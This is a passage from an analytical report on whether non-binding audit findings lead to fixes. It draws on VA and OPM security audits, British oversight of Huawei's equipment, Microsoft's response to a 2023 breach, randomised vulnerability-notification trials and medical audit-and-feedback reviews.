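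But Esser did not describe how the intruders got in, and without knowing that, nobody can say which recommendation would have stopped them. The OPM Office of the Inspector General, which had reason to claim vindication, wrote that the attack "may have been impossible to prevent" even in the most advanced network. An expired authorisation means that nobody has recently done a full check for holes, but it is not itself a hole that an intruder can use.

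A single breach is weak evidence about causes. Inspectors general have rated most large civilian agencies' security programmes ineffective, but thefts on the scale of OPM's are much rarer than those ratings. The open findings are good evidence that OPM was taking a large risk with sensitive records, and they would be equally good evidence if nobody had broken in.

### Why the findings come back

Divided responsibility is the explanation these audits support most. The VA Office of Inspector General describes an environment with "no single point of accountability", a phrase its contractor had used a year earlier. At some medical centres, several VA organisations share a local network, and nobody has clearly defined who owns certain devices on it, so those devices go unpatched.

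VA disputes this, saying that every system has an accountable security officer. Both claims could be true, because a server that belongs to no system may have no officer. VA has assigned about 95% of its network to particular systems, but many of the unassigned components are important servers.

OPM's experience suggests that putting one office in charge helps, since Esser saw security practices improve and become more consistent once professional officers took over. But this change wasn't enough to keep authorisations current, because the individual offices still had to start the process and pay for it.

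Some findings return because VA's systems are old. Many have been obsolete for years, and their vendors no longer issue security updates, so VA can't follow an instruction to install the latest patch. It has to replace these systems, which include some medical devices, or isolate them from the rest of the network. Other systems can't produce the activity logs that the auditors want VA to review.

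Plans to replace old systems can become a reason not to fix them. Officials told GAO that VA had not fixed some vulnerabilities on time partly because of a system migration, and OPM put off authorising systems until they had moved to the new infrastructure. Avoiding spending on an old system may be sensible, but only if it will soon be replaced.

Officials also blamed shortages of money and staff. VA told GAO that staff cuts had forced it to combine roles and reorganise responsibilities, which made it harder to keep POA&Ms in order. Turnover among senior officials may have made this worse. VA had an assistant secretary for information technology in November 2024, but an acting one responded to the fiscal 2024 audit, and the deputy secretary was filling the role when he responded to the next. The auditors don't name these changes as a cause, so their effect is a guess. But a new official has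 to learn the history of 17 old recommendations before making much progress on them.

Some fixes lapse because the task never ends. People leave VA all the time, so it can disable every former user's account in March and have more to disable by June. Authorisations expire and have to be renewed. A technician who sets up a computer from an outdated image can reintroduce a vulnerability that a colleague has already fixed. OPM fixed its authorisation process in 2011 and 2012, but the fix lasted about two years.

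Findings also return because of how recommendations are worded. VA's auditors ask it to ensure that recovery plans for "all systems and applications" are up to date and tested. Suppose that each VA system has a 95% chance of passing such a check, independently of the others. The chance that all 49 systems in a sample pass would be only 8%, so VA would usually fail. With a sample of 24, the chance of a clean result would rise to 29%, even though the systems would be no more secure.

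The auditors are not quite that strict. In fiscal 2024 they closed the recommendation on contractors' systems after finding "significantly fewer" deficiencies, which is not the same as none. But in the same audit they checked POA&Ms on 48 systems and found entries without the required details on only two. They kept the recommendation on tracking weaknesses open. (They had a stronger case for its companion, on closing entries with proper evidence, since several closures in their sample lacked it.)

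Auditors could get more recommendations closed by naming particular systems, and VA's record on MITRE's system findings suggests that the department would fix most of the systems named. But the same fault can turn up on other machines the next year, as with the invented agency's 14 servers.

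## Do repeated findings move a private company?

Repeated public criticism could push a private company harder than a department like VA, because the company might lose customers. The best-documented example is Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, whose products British specialists examined for more than a decade. Huawei fixed most of the individual flaws they reported, but at the end of 2020 the specialists still saw no overall improvement in its software engineering quality.

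### A centre that Huawei owned and paid for

In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Its staff, who numbered 30 in 2016 and 39 by 2020, tested the equipment that Huawei sold to British phone and broadband operators. They needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. When they found a flaw, they normally told Huawei, the affected operators and the government at the same time.

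From 2014 an oversight board reported every year to the National Security Adviser on the centre's work. A senior official of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired the board and later also ran the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on defence against hacking. The deputy chair was a Huawei executive. Every member, including Huawei's representatives, agreed to the reports and the criticism in them.

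The board could not tell operators what to buy, and Huawei's wider business was outside its remit. The NCSC had somewhat more power, because in extreme cases it could direct Huawei on how to repair equipment already in Britain. It did so once in 2019, so not every finding in this case was strictly non-binding.

Ernst & Young, an accounting firm, checked each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and never found a major problem. It did repeatedly find a minor one: Huawei delivered some of the equipment for testing late. The auditors counted four late hardware deliveries in their review of 2017, and six of the nine deliveries in 2020 were late. The board accepted the delays because they had not affected the centre's work.

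### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

In *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the risks to national security from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". Over five years the centre had seen a marked reduction in basic errors in Huawei's code, although it was still below good industry practice. The board reached the same verdict in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017).

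The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* lowered the board's verdict to "limited assurance", partly because the centre couldn't prove it was testing the right software. The centre examined source code, which programmers write, but machines run a binary, the file that a build process produces from that code. To know that the source code matched the software running in British networks, the centre had to build its own binary from the code and check that it was equivalent to the one in use.

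The centre had first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the code. Huawei's own developers also could not reliably build the same product twice. In response, Huawei sent all the code again in 2017, three months before the deadline. By the time of the 2018 report, it had worked with the centre to make one product build reliably. But no operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that British networks did not have.

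The other reason was an operating system that Huawei had bought from another company and used in many of its products. Mainstream support for it would end in 2020, years before some of those products were due to go out of service. The NCSC discovered this on a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017.

The centre evaluated 27 products in 2017, up from ten in 2015, and was looking much more closely at how Huawei built them, so the lower verdict doesn't mean that Huawei's engineering had got worse. The board had given its better verdict before the centre could complete the rather basic check of matching code to binaries. In 2016 the board had written only that early work on this check showed promise.

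Huawei said it was grateful for the feedback in the 2018 report and committed to addressing the issues, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*.

### "No material progress" and a $2 billion promise

Eight months later, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) found that Huawei had made "no material progress" on those issues. The centre had evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. Many were basic flaws, such as default passwords, and some serious ones had remained since earlier versions of the same products.

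*UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, called the UK report the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security by any national government so far. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted them.

To check whether Huawei was improving, the centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The later version, which was supposed to include all of Huawei's improvements, was better in some ways. It contained six full copies of OpenSSL, a free library that many products use to encrypt network traffic, down from 70 in the older version. But it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

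The centre also checked whether programmers followed Huawei's own rules for safe memory handling. On one circuit board exposed to outside traffic, 22% of direct calls to one family of text-copying functions used unsafe versions. Some code redefined a safe function as an unsafe one, so a reviewer would see the safe name while the machine ran the unsafe one. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

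In September 2018 the board had asked Huawei for a plan to fix this one product. The document Huawei sent in October mostly described its existing procedures and how they were meant to work. The NCSC and the operators gave Huawei another four weeks, but saw no real progress at the next meeting. Huawei then accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on transforming software engineering across the company.

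The board welcomed the money but called it "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". It had reason to be cautious. Britain had first demanded in 2010 that Huawei keep proper track of the code and tools that went into each product. In 2016 the centre described many of the remaining problems in a report. Huawei rejected the findings, but later work confirmed them. The board also noted that similar promises from Huawei in 2012 had produced no "discernible improvements".

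### Flaws fixed, process unchanged

Huawei did better at fixing specific faults that others had pointed out. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), which covered 2019, reported "limited progress". Huawei had fixed most of the individual faults from earlier quality reviews, and the centre could now match code to binaries for eight product builds instead of one. But Huawei had done this as a special project for Britain. The NCSC wanted such improvements to come from Huawei's normal software development, and doubted that these would last.

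The clearest example of the difference is the critical vulnerabilities that the centre found in 2019 in equipment connecting customers to fixed-line networks. Huawei patched them within the agreed time, but in doing so added a command that could switch off the product's backup protections. The board described this as "a complete lack of security awareness". The NCSC had also required Huawei to rewrite the faulty code completely, but Huawei left some of it unchanged, though it changed much of it.

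Progress on the old operating system was slow at first. Work in the networks began 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem. By December 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards. In 2020 they dealt with another 35%, despite the pandemic and the need to visit many of the sites in person.

A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, leaving 25% that Huawei and the operators still had to fix. Only the first two groups, 52% in total, were actually repaired. The 23% left the plan because of their age, and the board did not say whether operators had taken them out of service.

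The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) gave Huawei its best marks for repairs, finding that the company had effectively fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020 and the critical ones from 2019. The centre had re-examined the part of the faulty code that Huawei rewrote, which is stronger evidence than a company's own statement. Yet the board saw "no overall improvement" in engineering quality over the year.

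Like VA, Huawei fixed system findings much more readily than programme findings. It may have had an extra reason to move slowly on its engineering process, because it sold equipment worldwide and Britain was asking it to change the whole company.

The reports can't show that Huawei's $2 billion transformation plan would have failed. Huawei had estimated that the transformation would take three to five years, and the NCSC's technical director considered five years close to the best case. By the end of 2020 it was only two years in. The evidence for that year was also thinner, because the pandemic had cut product evaluations from 42 to 24 and the centre completed just one software quality report. But by the end of 2019 the NCSC had still seen no credible version of the plan, nor a reasonable breakdown of how Huawei would spend the money.

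### Why Britain ordered the equipment removed

In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei but barred it from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%. It also required the NCSC to run a plan for managing the risks, which included the centre's continued work. By then the board had published two reports giving only limited assurance, and the centre had finished its tests for 2019. The government could have ordered Huawei's removal at that point if the findings alone had been enough to justify it.

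The government reversed the decision on 14 July 2020, telling operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The main change was in American policy. The United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and in May 2020 it tightened the rules on chips that foreign factories made for Huawei using American technology, so Huawei would have to redesign products around other components. The NCSC said it was concerned that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance for some of these products.

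The HCSEC Oversight Board said it had no input into the 2020 decisions. A year earlier it had stressed that its conclusions were only part of the evidence for the government's review of telecoms suppliers. US sanctions therefore better explain the order and its timing, though they may not be the whole explanation, since the US government had also been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei on wider security grounds.

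The findings still mattered indirectly. The NCSC could offer limited assurance only because it had learned from years of testing where the defects in existing equipment were. Redesigned products would make much of that knowledge out of date, and the NCSC had no confidence in the process that would produce them. A supplier with reliable engineering might have been easier to keep through a change of chips. The repeated findings probably weakened Huawei's position when the sanctions came, but they did not get it removed on their own.

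### Microsoft after the 2023 breach

The closest American comparison is a single review rather than a yearly one. In 2023 intruders whom US officials linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, investigated but could not compel Microsoft to do anything.

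In April 2024 the panel concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Of the panel's 25 recommendations, 16 applied to Microsoft, according to the company's president, Brad Smith. He told a House committee that June that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security and expanded its Secure Future Initiative, which it had begun five months before the report.

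Microsoft reported that by April 2025 the equivalent of 34,000 engineers had worked on the programme. Of its 28 objectives, five were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress. In a change directly relevant to the breach, Microsoft had moved the service that signs login tokens for consumer accounts onto better-protected machines. But the panel had found that Microsoft still didn't know how the intruders got the key, so nobody could be sure that the company had fixed the weakness they used.

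In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first patches proved incomplete. That September Senator Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft for negligent security. SharePoint had played no part in the 2023 breach, so neither event shows that Microsoft ignored the panel. But the incomplete patches suggest that the wider engineering problems were not over.

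The panel could not check for itself because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the panel's, in January 2025. At the time, the panel was investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

### Publicity, customers, cost and proof

Both companies responded to severe public criticism with a large, company-wide programme, but publicity alone doesn't explain either response. Huawei had been hearing much of the criticism since 2010, and it announced its $2 billion programme only after the board and the operators had rejected its plan for a single product. Microsoft expanded its programme after one report, but also after a serious breach had exposed senior American officials' email.

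Huawei's customers had limited power over it. Operators could refuse to buy from Huawei, but they already had its equipment across the country, and replacing it was expensive. The British government estimated that its 2020 restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Some operators also did not press Huawei very hard. One installed a Huawei text-message system despite problems in the centre's evaluation. It expected to upgrade to a version the centre could test, but had not done so by the time of the 2018 report. The US government depends at least as heavily on Microsoft's software, and replacing it would also be slow and expensive.

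The remedies were expensive for both companies, but there is no count of how many vulnerabilities the spending prevented. Huawei's $2 billion was a promise, and Microsoft's figure of 34,000 engineers measures only effort.

The biggest difference was who checked the repairs. Huawei's centre had the source code and the equipment, and in 2019 it wrote eight reports on whether Huawei's fixes had worked and on the quality of its software. Britain learned from this work that a patch had introduced a new weakness. For Microsoft, the public mostly has the company's own progress reports. Microsoft's record could look better than Huawei's only because no outside team with the same access was publishing what it found.

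Two cases can't show how private companies usually respond. Both are famous because something went badly wrong, and companies that quietly fixed their problems after a first audit would attract little attention. The two cases also don't isolate the effect of the findings, because Huawei was facing sanctions and the loss of a national market, and Microsoft had just been through a breach and a congressional hearing. Estimating that effect would require a comparison with similar companies that faced the same pressures without the audits.

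## Do audits without sanctions cause improvement?

Huawei and Microsoft both acted after public criticism, but either company might have done some of the same work without it. GAO's implementation rates for federal agencies have the same limitation, because they include any changes the agencies would have made anyway.

The number of fixes to subtract could be large. VA said it had already begun or finished much of what its auditors recommended. If that is right, the auditors will eventually close those recommendations and VA's closure rate will rise, even though the audit caused none of that work.

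Auditors also choose what to recommend, which affects the share of their recommendations that agencies implement. An auditor who learns that an agency has just bought a patching tool may recommend installing it, which the agency was going to do anyway. If another auditor concentrates on problems that an agency has neglected for a decade, her implementation rate may be low even if her reports speed up the repairs.

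Comparing agencies before and after an audit can overstate its effect if they were chosen for their poor results. Suppose an auditor ranks 100 offices by how many updates they are missing in April and audits the worst ten. Some of the ten are badly run, but others just had a bad month, perhaps because a technician was ill. By October, the ten will probably be missing fewer updates on average, even if the auditor never sends them the reports.

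To show that audit findings cause fixes, someone has to find the same weakness at many organisations, notify a randomly chosen half, leave the rest as a control group, wait, and retest them all. Random selection means the two groups differ only by the notice and by chance. The effect of the notice is the share fixed in the notified group minus the share fixed in the control group. Surveys that ask officials whether an audit influenced them can't replace the control group, because the officials don't know what they would have done without it.

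Government auditors can hardly withhold their findings from half of the agencies they audit to test whether the findings cause improvement. Security researchers can run such a test more easily, because they can scan the internet for thousands of strangers' vulnerable machines and choose when to email the owners. Their notices are entirely non-binding, since the owners don't even have to reply.

### Heartbleed, and what 100 emails achieved

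Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library also found in Huawei's base stations. It let attackers steal the private keys that protect a server's traffic. It became public on 7 April 2014, and attempts to exploit it began within a day.

Later that month, researchers at the University of Michigan and other institutions looked for machines that were still vulnerable. They left out devices that owners probably could not patch, and traced most of the rest to about 4,600 contact addresses that network operators publish for complaints. On 28 April they emailed a random half of the contacts a list of their vulnerable machines and a link to a recovery guide. The other half served as the control group until 7 May, when they received the email too.

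The researchers rescanned the machines every eight hours and counted a contact as having begun to patch once at least one machine on its list was safe. After a day, 20.6% of the notified contacts had begun patching, compared with 10.8% of the control group. After eight days, the shares were 39.5% and 26.8%.

By the eighth day, 39.5% of the contacts that received an email had begun patching. Judging by the control group, about 26.8% would have begun anyway, so the emails produced 12.7 extra responses per 100 sent, or about one for every eight. Someone who had emailed everybody at once would have had no control group and could have credited the emails with the full 39.5%, about three times their real effect.

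An increase in patching from 26.8% to 39.5% can be reported as 12.7 percentage points or as 47%, which sounds larger. The percentage-point figure is more useful for deciding whether to send notices because it gives the number of extra fixes per 100 notices.

Once the control group received its own email, it caught up, and about 57% of both groups had begun patching within a couple of weeks. The emails clearly made operators act sooner, which mattered a good deal because attackers were already scanning. Because every group was eventually notified, we don't know whether the emails also increased the number of operators who acted.

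### Direct emails and intermediaries

Several of the same researchers then studied a wider range of weaknesses in *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016). They scanned for industrial control systems exposed to the internet, firewalls that left gaps for traffic using newer internet addresses, and servers that attackers could use to flood a victim with traffic. They found about 12,000 contacts and varied the warning's recipient, length and language.

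For the control systems and the flooding servers, the researchers notified a random quarter of contacts only after the experiment ended. The firewall test had no true control group because a paper describing the problem was about to come out and the researchers felt obliged to warn everyone. As a weaker comparison, they used the rate of repairs in the 25 days before the emails.

After two weeks, operators who had received a detailed email were three times as likely as the control group to have fixed a control system, and 2.4 times as likely to have fixed a firewall. But even with the best message, no more than 18% of contacts fixed anything, about 11 percentage points more than would have done so without it. Many of those who acted fixed only some of their machines.

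None of the emails had a significant effect on the flooding servers. Their operators had already ignored warnings from others and attackers' use of the servers.

Notices sent through intermediaries were less effective than direct emails. Two days after the firewall notices went out, 9.8% of operators who had been sent a detailed email directly had acted, compared with 3.1% when the researchers contacted a national response team instead. When they asked the US team to pass the warning on to other countries' teams, only 1.4% had acted, and the final result was indistinguishable from sending nothing. The researchers suspected that the US team never forwarded the warnings.

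### Old news and new flaws

Website owners responded very differently to two kinds of flaw in a trial the same year. In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) found 43,865 sites running WordPress, a popular publishing program, with publicly known flaws that already had patches. They also found 925 popular sites with flaws they had discovered themselves. They divided each set into five equal groups, notified four through different channels and did not notify the fifth. They sent the emails on 14 January and reminders two and four weeks later.

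By 16 February, 25.8% of the notified WordPress sites were no longer exploitable, compared with 23.3% of the control group, so the notices produced only 2.5 extra fixes per 100 sites. For the newly discovered flaws, the shares were 12.6% and 2.2%, so the notices produced 10.4 extra fixes per 100 sites. An auditor who looked only at the share of notified sites fixed would wrongly conclude that the WordPress notices had worked twice as well.

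The best channel for WordPress was an email to the contact registered for the site's address, which added only 3.2 fixes per 100, a relative increase of 13.8%. Stock and colleagues' *Errata Slip* (2016) corrects the relative increase from the 15.4% first published.

Of the 2,043 WordPress sites in the control group that stopped being exploitable, 360 had gone offline or stopped using WordPress rather than being repaired. The control group may also have benefited from the emails, because some people owned sites in several groups, and one administrator who received a notice about a single site fixed several at once. A later trial with online advertising companies had the same difficulty. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) defends keeping the control group uninformed until the end, on the grounds that its members might otherwise have pressed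 their business partners in the notified group to act.

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2017 on two more weaknesses, monitoring more than 24,000 sites for six weeks (*Didn't You Hear Me*, 2018). Some sites had newer WordPress flaws. Others had publicly accessible Git repositories, which contain the full history of a site's source code and sometimes passwords. The researchers sent six versions of their email and two reminders.

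The table shows the trials that reported exact shares for both groups, with averages across the different messages and channels.

| Weakness | Time after first notice | Fixed, notified group | Fixed, control group | Extra fixes per 100 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 (at least one machine) | 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 |
| Known WordPress flaws, 2016 | 33 days | 25.8% | 23.3% | 2.5 |
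| Newly discovered site flaws, 2016 | 33 days | 12.6% | 2.2% | 10.4 |
| Open Git repositories, 2017 | 6 weeks | 24.1% | 13.0% | 11.1 |
| Known WordPress flaws, 2017 | 6 weeks | 16.5% | 14.2% | 2.3 |

The two WordPress results are almost identical, although the flaws and messages differed. In 2017, only one of the six WordPress emails did significantly better than sending no email.

Notices seem to work best when owners learn something new from them. Few owners could have heard of a flaw that the researchers had just discovered, but the WordPress patch had been available for some time, and most diligent owners had presumably installed it. The flooding servers also fit this pattern. Heartbleed fits less well because the flaw had been public for three weeks, though operators may have known about it without knowing which of their machines still had it.

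Novelty is only one possible explanation. Stock and colleagues suggest that Git users are more technically skilled, and that many of the WordPress sites were barely maintained. Among WordPress owners who had read the detailed report, those who fixed the flaw had last updated their site's content an average of 60 days earlier, compared with 115 days for those who didn't.

### Letters, demonstrations and quarantine

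Later researchers mostly tried to improve the message or its delivery. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) summarises earlier trials, in which notices usually raised the share of weaknesses fixed and fuller messages helped. Recipients often wanted a tool to check their own repairs, but providing one had made little difference. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) describes a one-month trial with a control group that was not notified, in which paper letters did better than email. *Make notifications great again* (2017) reports that, for badly configured nameservers (the machines that translate web addresses into numbers), demonstrating the weakness worked no better than simply describing it.

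A trial of a stronger measure shows especially clearly why a control group matters. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, tested whether quarantining vulnerable machines until their owners repaired them worked better than sending an email. With quarantine, 87% of owners fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who were only emailed and over half of those who received no notice. Without that last group, the email would have seemed much more effective than it was. Any count of repairs after a voluntary warning, including the warnings CISA sends to American organisations, should likewise be reduced by the number that would have happened anyway.

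### Does telling people again help?

At most one reminder helped in these trials. Li and colleagues found that a second round of messages produced no further patching. In the 2017 Git trial, the notified group was seven percentage points ahead of the control group after two weeks. The lead grew to 11 points after the first reminder, but the second reminder added nothing. The trial had no notified group that was exempt from reminders, so some of the growth may have come from slow responses to the first email.

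Stock and colleagues recommended frequent reminders after their 2016 trial because each one led more people to open the detailed report. Opening it did not necessarily lead to a repair. For WordPress, most of the extra repairs came in the first week. After that, owners in the notified groups fixed their sites at nearly the same pace as those in the control group.

A reminder can reach someone who missed or forgot the first message, but it is less likely to move someone who read it and decided not to act. Stock and colleagues wrote to 360 owners of WordPress sites who had opened the report but left the flaw in place, to ask why. Only 15 replied. Six thought a repair was unnecessary, some of them because they planned to leave WordPress. VA and OPM gave a similar reason for neglecting systems they meant to replace. One site owner had fixed the flaw, but it had come back.

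People don't reliably respond faster when a problem recurs, either. Researchers studied 760,935 website hijackings that Google detected in 2014 and 2015. Over 12% of the sites were hijacked again within 30 days of being cleaned up. Among sites hijacked several times, 53% tended to take longer to recover each time, and 36% tended to recover faster. The study was observational, and later attacks may have been harder to clean up.

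### Doctors who see their own figures

The largest body of experiments on non-binding audits comes from medicine. In "audit and feedback", someone measures how often health professionals follow a standard, such as prescribing the right drug, and shows them the results. *Audit and feedback* (2026), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. Doctors received the feedback in 81% of the trials.

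A Cochrane review compared feedback with no feedback on 558 yes-or-no measures of practice from 177 trials. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. If doctors followed a guideline for 60 of every 100 patients without feedback, they would typically follow it for about 63 with feedback. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so feedback had no effect or made practice worse on at least a quarter of the measures.

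The average improvement was 6.2 points, higher than the median, after the reviewers gave larger trials more weight and adjusted for multiple measures from the same trial. Cochrane has moderate confidence in that figure. But most trials combined feedback with something else, usually training or reminders, and effects were larger in trials with more of these additions, so they probably account for some of the improvement.

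Feedback tends to be less effective at stopping a practice. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (2025) pools six trials that used feedback to reduce care of little value to patients. The odds of giving such care fell by 18%, though the certainty of the evidence was low. If doctors had been giving it to 30% of patients, that reduction would bring the figure to about 26%. The range of effects expected in a new trial included an increase.

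Some features of feedback went with larger effects in Cochrane's analysis:

- figures on the recipient's own practice, not the team's
- comparison with the best performers or a benchmark (comparison with the average made no significant difference)
- a respected local colleague to promote the change
- a conversation as well as a written report
- help with using the feedback, and an action plan

There was also more improvement where performance had been poor to begin with, which left more room for it.

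Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers. *Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices* (2024), a review of requests for scans, reports that an earlier Cochrane analysis had linked repeated feedback to larger effects. The 2024 review itself found no link between the number of reports doctors received and how much their ordering fell. However, in one trial it covers that compared one report with two directly, two worked better.

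These findings conflict less than they seem to. Cochrane compared different trials, and researchers may have planned repeated feedback for the habits that were hardest to change, so the analysis can't show that a second report does harm. But it gives auditors little reason to expect repetition alone to make a recommendation more effective.

### From a web server to a department

An inspector general's report reaches the responsible officials, and they have to answer it in writing, whereas many of the emails from strangers never reached anyone and spam filters stopped others. In one group in the 2017 trial, researchers could confirm that 32% of the owners of open Git repositories had opened the message. Of those, 37% closed the repository, compared with 13% of the control group. People who open such emails may be more careful than average, so the difference may overstate the effect somewhat,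 but it suggests that getting a notice to the right person matters a lot.

Officials may also fix weaknesses before the next audit because they know the auditors will return. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) advises researchers to consider hiding that they are running an experiment, because people who know about it may behave differently. With an audit, that change in behaviour is part of the purpose. An agency that expects a scan in April may patch its servers in March, and no count of recommendations will include those repairs. The email trials could not measure this effect either. Choosing who is audited by lottery, as Brazil has done with municipalities, makes it possible to measure the effect, but the Brazilian audits carried the threat of prosecution.

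Repeat findings are at a disadvantage because they provide little new information. VA already knew about almost all the weaknesses in its latest audit, which makes it more like the WordPress owners and the operators of flooding servers than like people learning of a flaw for the first time. A repeat finding has to work mainly through pressure, such as publicity or an awkward hearing in Congress. The emails applied no such pressure, so the trials can't show how much it adds.

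Recipients in the trials also had much less to do than an organisation with a programme finding, which may have to settle who is responsible for patching. Most only had to install an update or change a setting. Compliance fell sharply when a fix had a second step, as with Heartbleed. Owners patched 73% of the vulnerable machines within a month. But intruders might already have stolen the keys, so security experts also advised owners to replace their certificates, the files that prove a site's identity. Only about 10% of the vulnerable popular sites did so, and 14% of those reused the old key, which gave them no protection.

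Individual doctors can also change their practice more easily. A doctor can prescribe differently the next day, while a chief information officer needs money to replace an obsolete system and often needs other offices to agree. A yearly security audit also mostly describes a whole organisation's performance, the kind of feedback that Cochrane found less effective. OPM's auditors suggested including security compliance in individual officials' performance standards, which would bring the feedback closer to the kind that worked better.

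The timescales also differ. The internet trials lasted between eight days and six weeks, while VA gave itself more than a year for much of its programme work. A department that had fixed nothing after six weeks might still be seriously reorganising.

Non-binding findings therefore probably cause some repairs, at least of single, fixable faults that the owner didn't know about. In the trials, notices about such faults led to roughly ten extra fixes per 100 overall. For a programme finding in its fourth year, two or three per 100 seems a better starting guess, but none of these trials tested such a finding.

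A direct test on federal agencies would be difficult even if the law allowed it. With 24 large agencies split into two groups of 12, an effect of ten percentage points would amount to about one extra agency, which could easily be luck. Auditors could learn more inside a single department. If they found the same fault at 40 field offices, they could report it to all of them and visit a random 20 again after three months. That would measure the effect of the extra visit without hiding a weakness from anyone. The offices would need separate administrators, though, or a repair prompted by a visit to one office might spread to offices in the comparison group.

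## Which recommendations are acted on, and under what conditions?

Experiments on government departments are rare, so most research on why officials act on recommendations relies on asking them or their auditors. This research is mainly about performance audits, which examine how well a public programme works. Like security audits, they usually end in non-binding recommendations, but they cover every area of government, so the findings of this research may not all apply to fixing security weaknesses.

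Put's *The Impact of Performance Auditing* reviewed 31 studies from 1980 to 2017 and concluded that performance audits have a moderate positive effect on the audited organisations. He works for Belgium's national audit office, the Court of Audit, and was writing in the journal of INTOSAI, the international association of such offices, but he relied on academic research because audit offices' own figures could be biased.

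### What the researchers asked

For *Are Performance Audits Useful?*, Torres, Yetano and Pina (2016) sent questionnaires in 2012 to 112 national and regional audit bodies in Europe. They received 55 replies, covering 17 countries and the European Court of Auditors. Of the bodies that replied, 44 carried out performance audits. The researchers sorted these into four groups according to their practices and named most of the groups after the countries that dominated them.

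The table shows how many bodies in each group said that they follow up on recommendations at least to some extent, that parliament discusses their reports in most cases, and that organisations carry out their recommendations at least to some extent.

| Group | Bodies | Check on recommendations | Parliament discusses reports | Recommendations carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-Nordic | 12 | 11 (92%) | 8 (67%) | 9 (75%) |
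| Germanic | 11 | 6 (55%) | 10 (91%) | 6 (55%) |
| French | 9 | 9 (100%) | 2 (22%) | 2 (22%) |
| Other | 12 | 4 (33%) | 8 (67%) | 3 (25%) |

Only 20 of the 44 audit bodies gave a favourable answer on implementation. These answers are the auditors' opinions of how the audited organisations behave. The researchers compared them with the bodies' published reports, but not with what the organisations had changed.

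*Supreme Audit Institutions in a High‐impact Context* (Johnsen, Reichborn-Kjennerud and colleagues, 2019) surveyed civil servants in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden who had dealt with performance audits of their organisations between 2005 and 2012. Of the 1,202 surveyed, 643 replied, but many skipped questions, so the analysis of what leads to change includes 172 people. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 3.2 for whether the organisation had made changes because of the audit and 3.3 for whether the audit had been useful.

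The correlation between how useful officials found an audit and how much change they reported was only 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match, so many officials who found an audit useful did not report much change. According to Johnsen and colleagues, Raudla and colleagues also found in Estonia in 2016 that officials considered the audits useful although few changes followed.

Keulen's *Boost the Impact of Your Performance Audits* reports on a survey of Dutch ministries about audits from 2018 to 2021. The ministries rated the overall effect at 4.5 out of 7, similar to the result in Canada and higher than Belgium's 3.2. The audits changed how officials thought more than what they did. Keulen advises the Netherlands Court of Audit, but two researchers at Leiden University conducted the survey.

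The agreement between countries is weaker evidence than it appears, because the surveys share methods or questions. Morin developed the approach in Canada in 2001. Van Loocke and Put, who reviewed 14 studies in 2011, repeated it in a Dutch case study and concluded that Morin's findings still held, with audits having an effect, but perhaps a modest one. The Nordic researchers adapted some of Morin's questions, the Estonian study used the Nordic questionnaire, and the later Dutch survey reused a questionnaire from Morin's work in Canada. If officials tend to exaggerate how much they changed, all these surveys could share the error. Johnsen and colleagues suspect instead that officials may understate the changes because the auditors had criticised them.

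None of these surveys counted repairs or randomly assigned any condition, so they don't strongly support any proposed condition. A few conditions have moderate support because several studies had similar results.

### A specific recommendation

Moderate evidence supports the view that specific, feasible recommendations are more likely to be acted on. Keulen finds that officials value concrete recommendations more and that these have more effect. According to Put, good reports are one of nine factors that make audits more effective, and feasible recommendations are part of a good report.

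In the Nordic survey, the quality of the report was the clearest predictor of change. Officials who rated quality one point higher rated change 0.37 points higher on average, after adjusting for other factors. Raudla and colleagues found the same link in Estonia. But the Nordic measure of quality combined eight statements, only one of which was that the conclusions were concrete. Each official also rated both quality and change, so an official who resented the audit may have marked down both.

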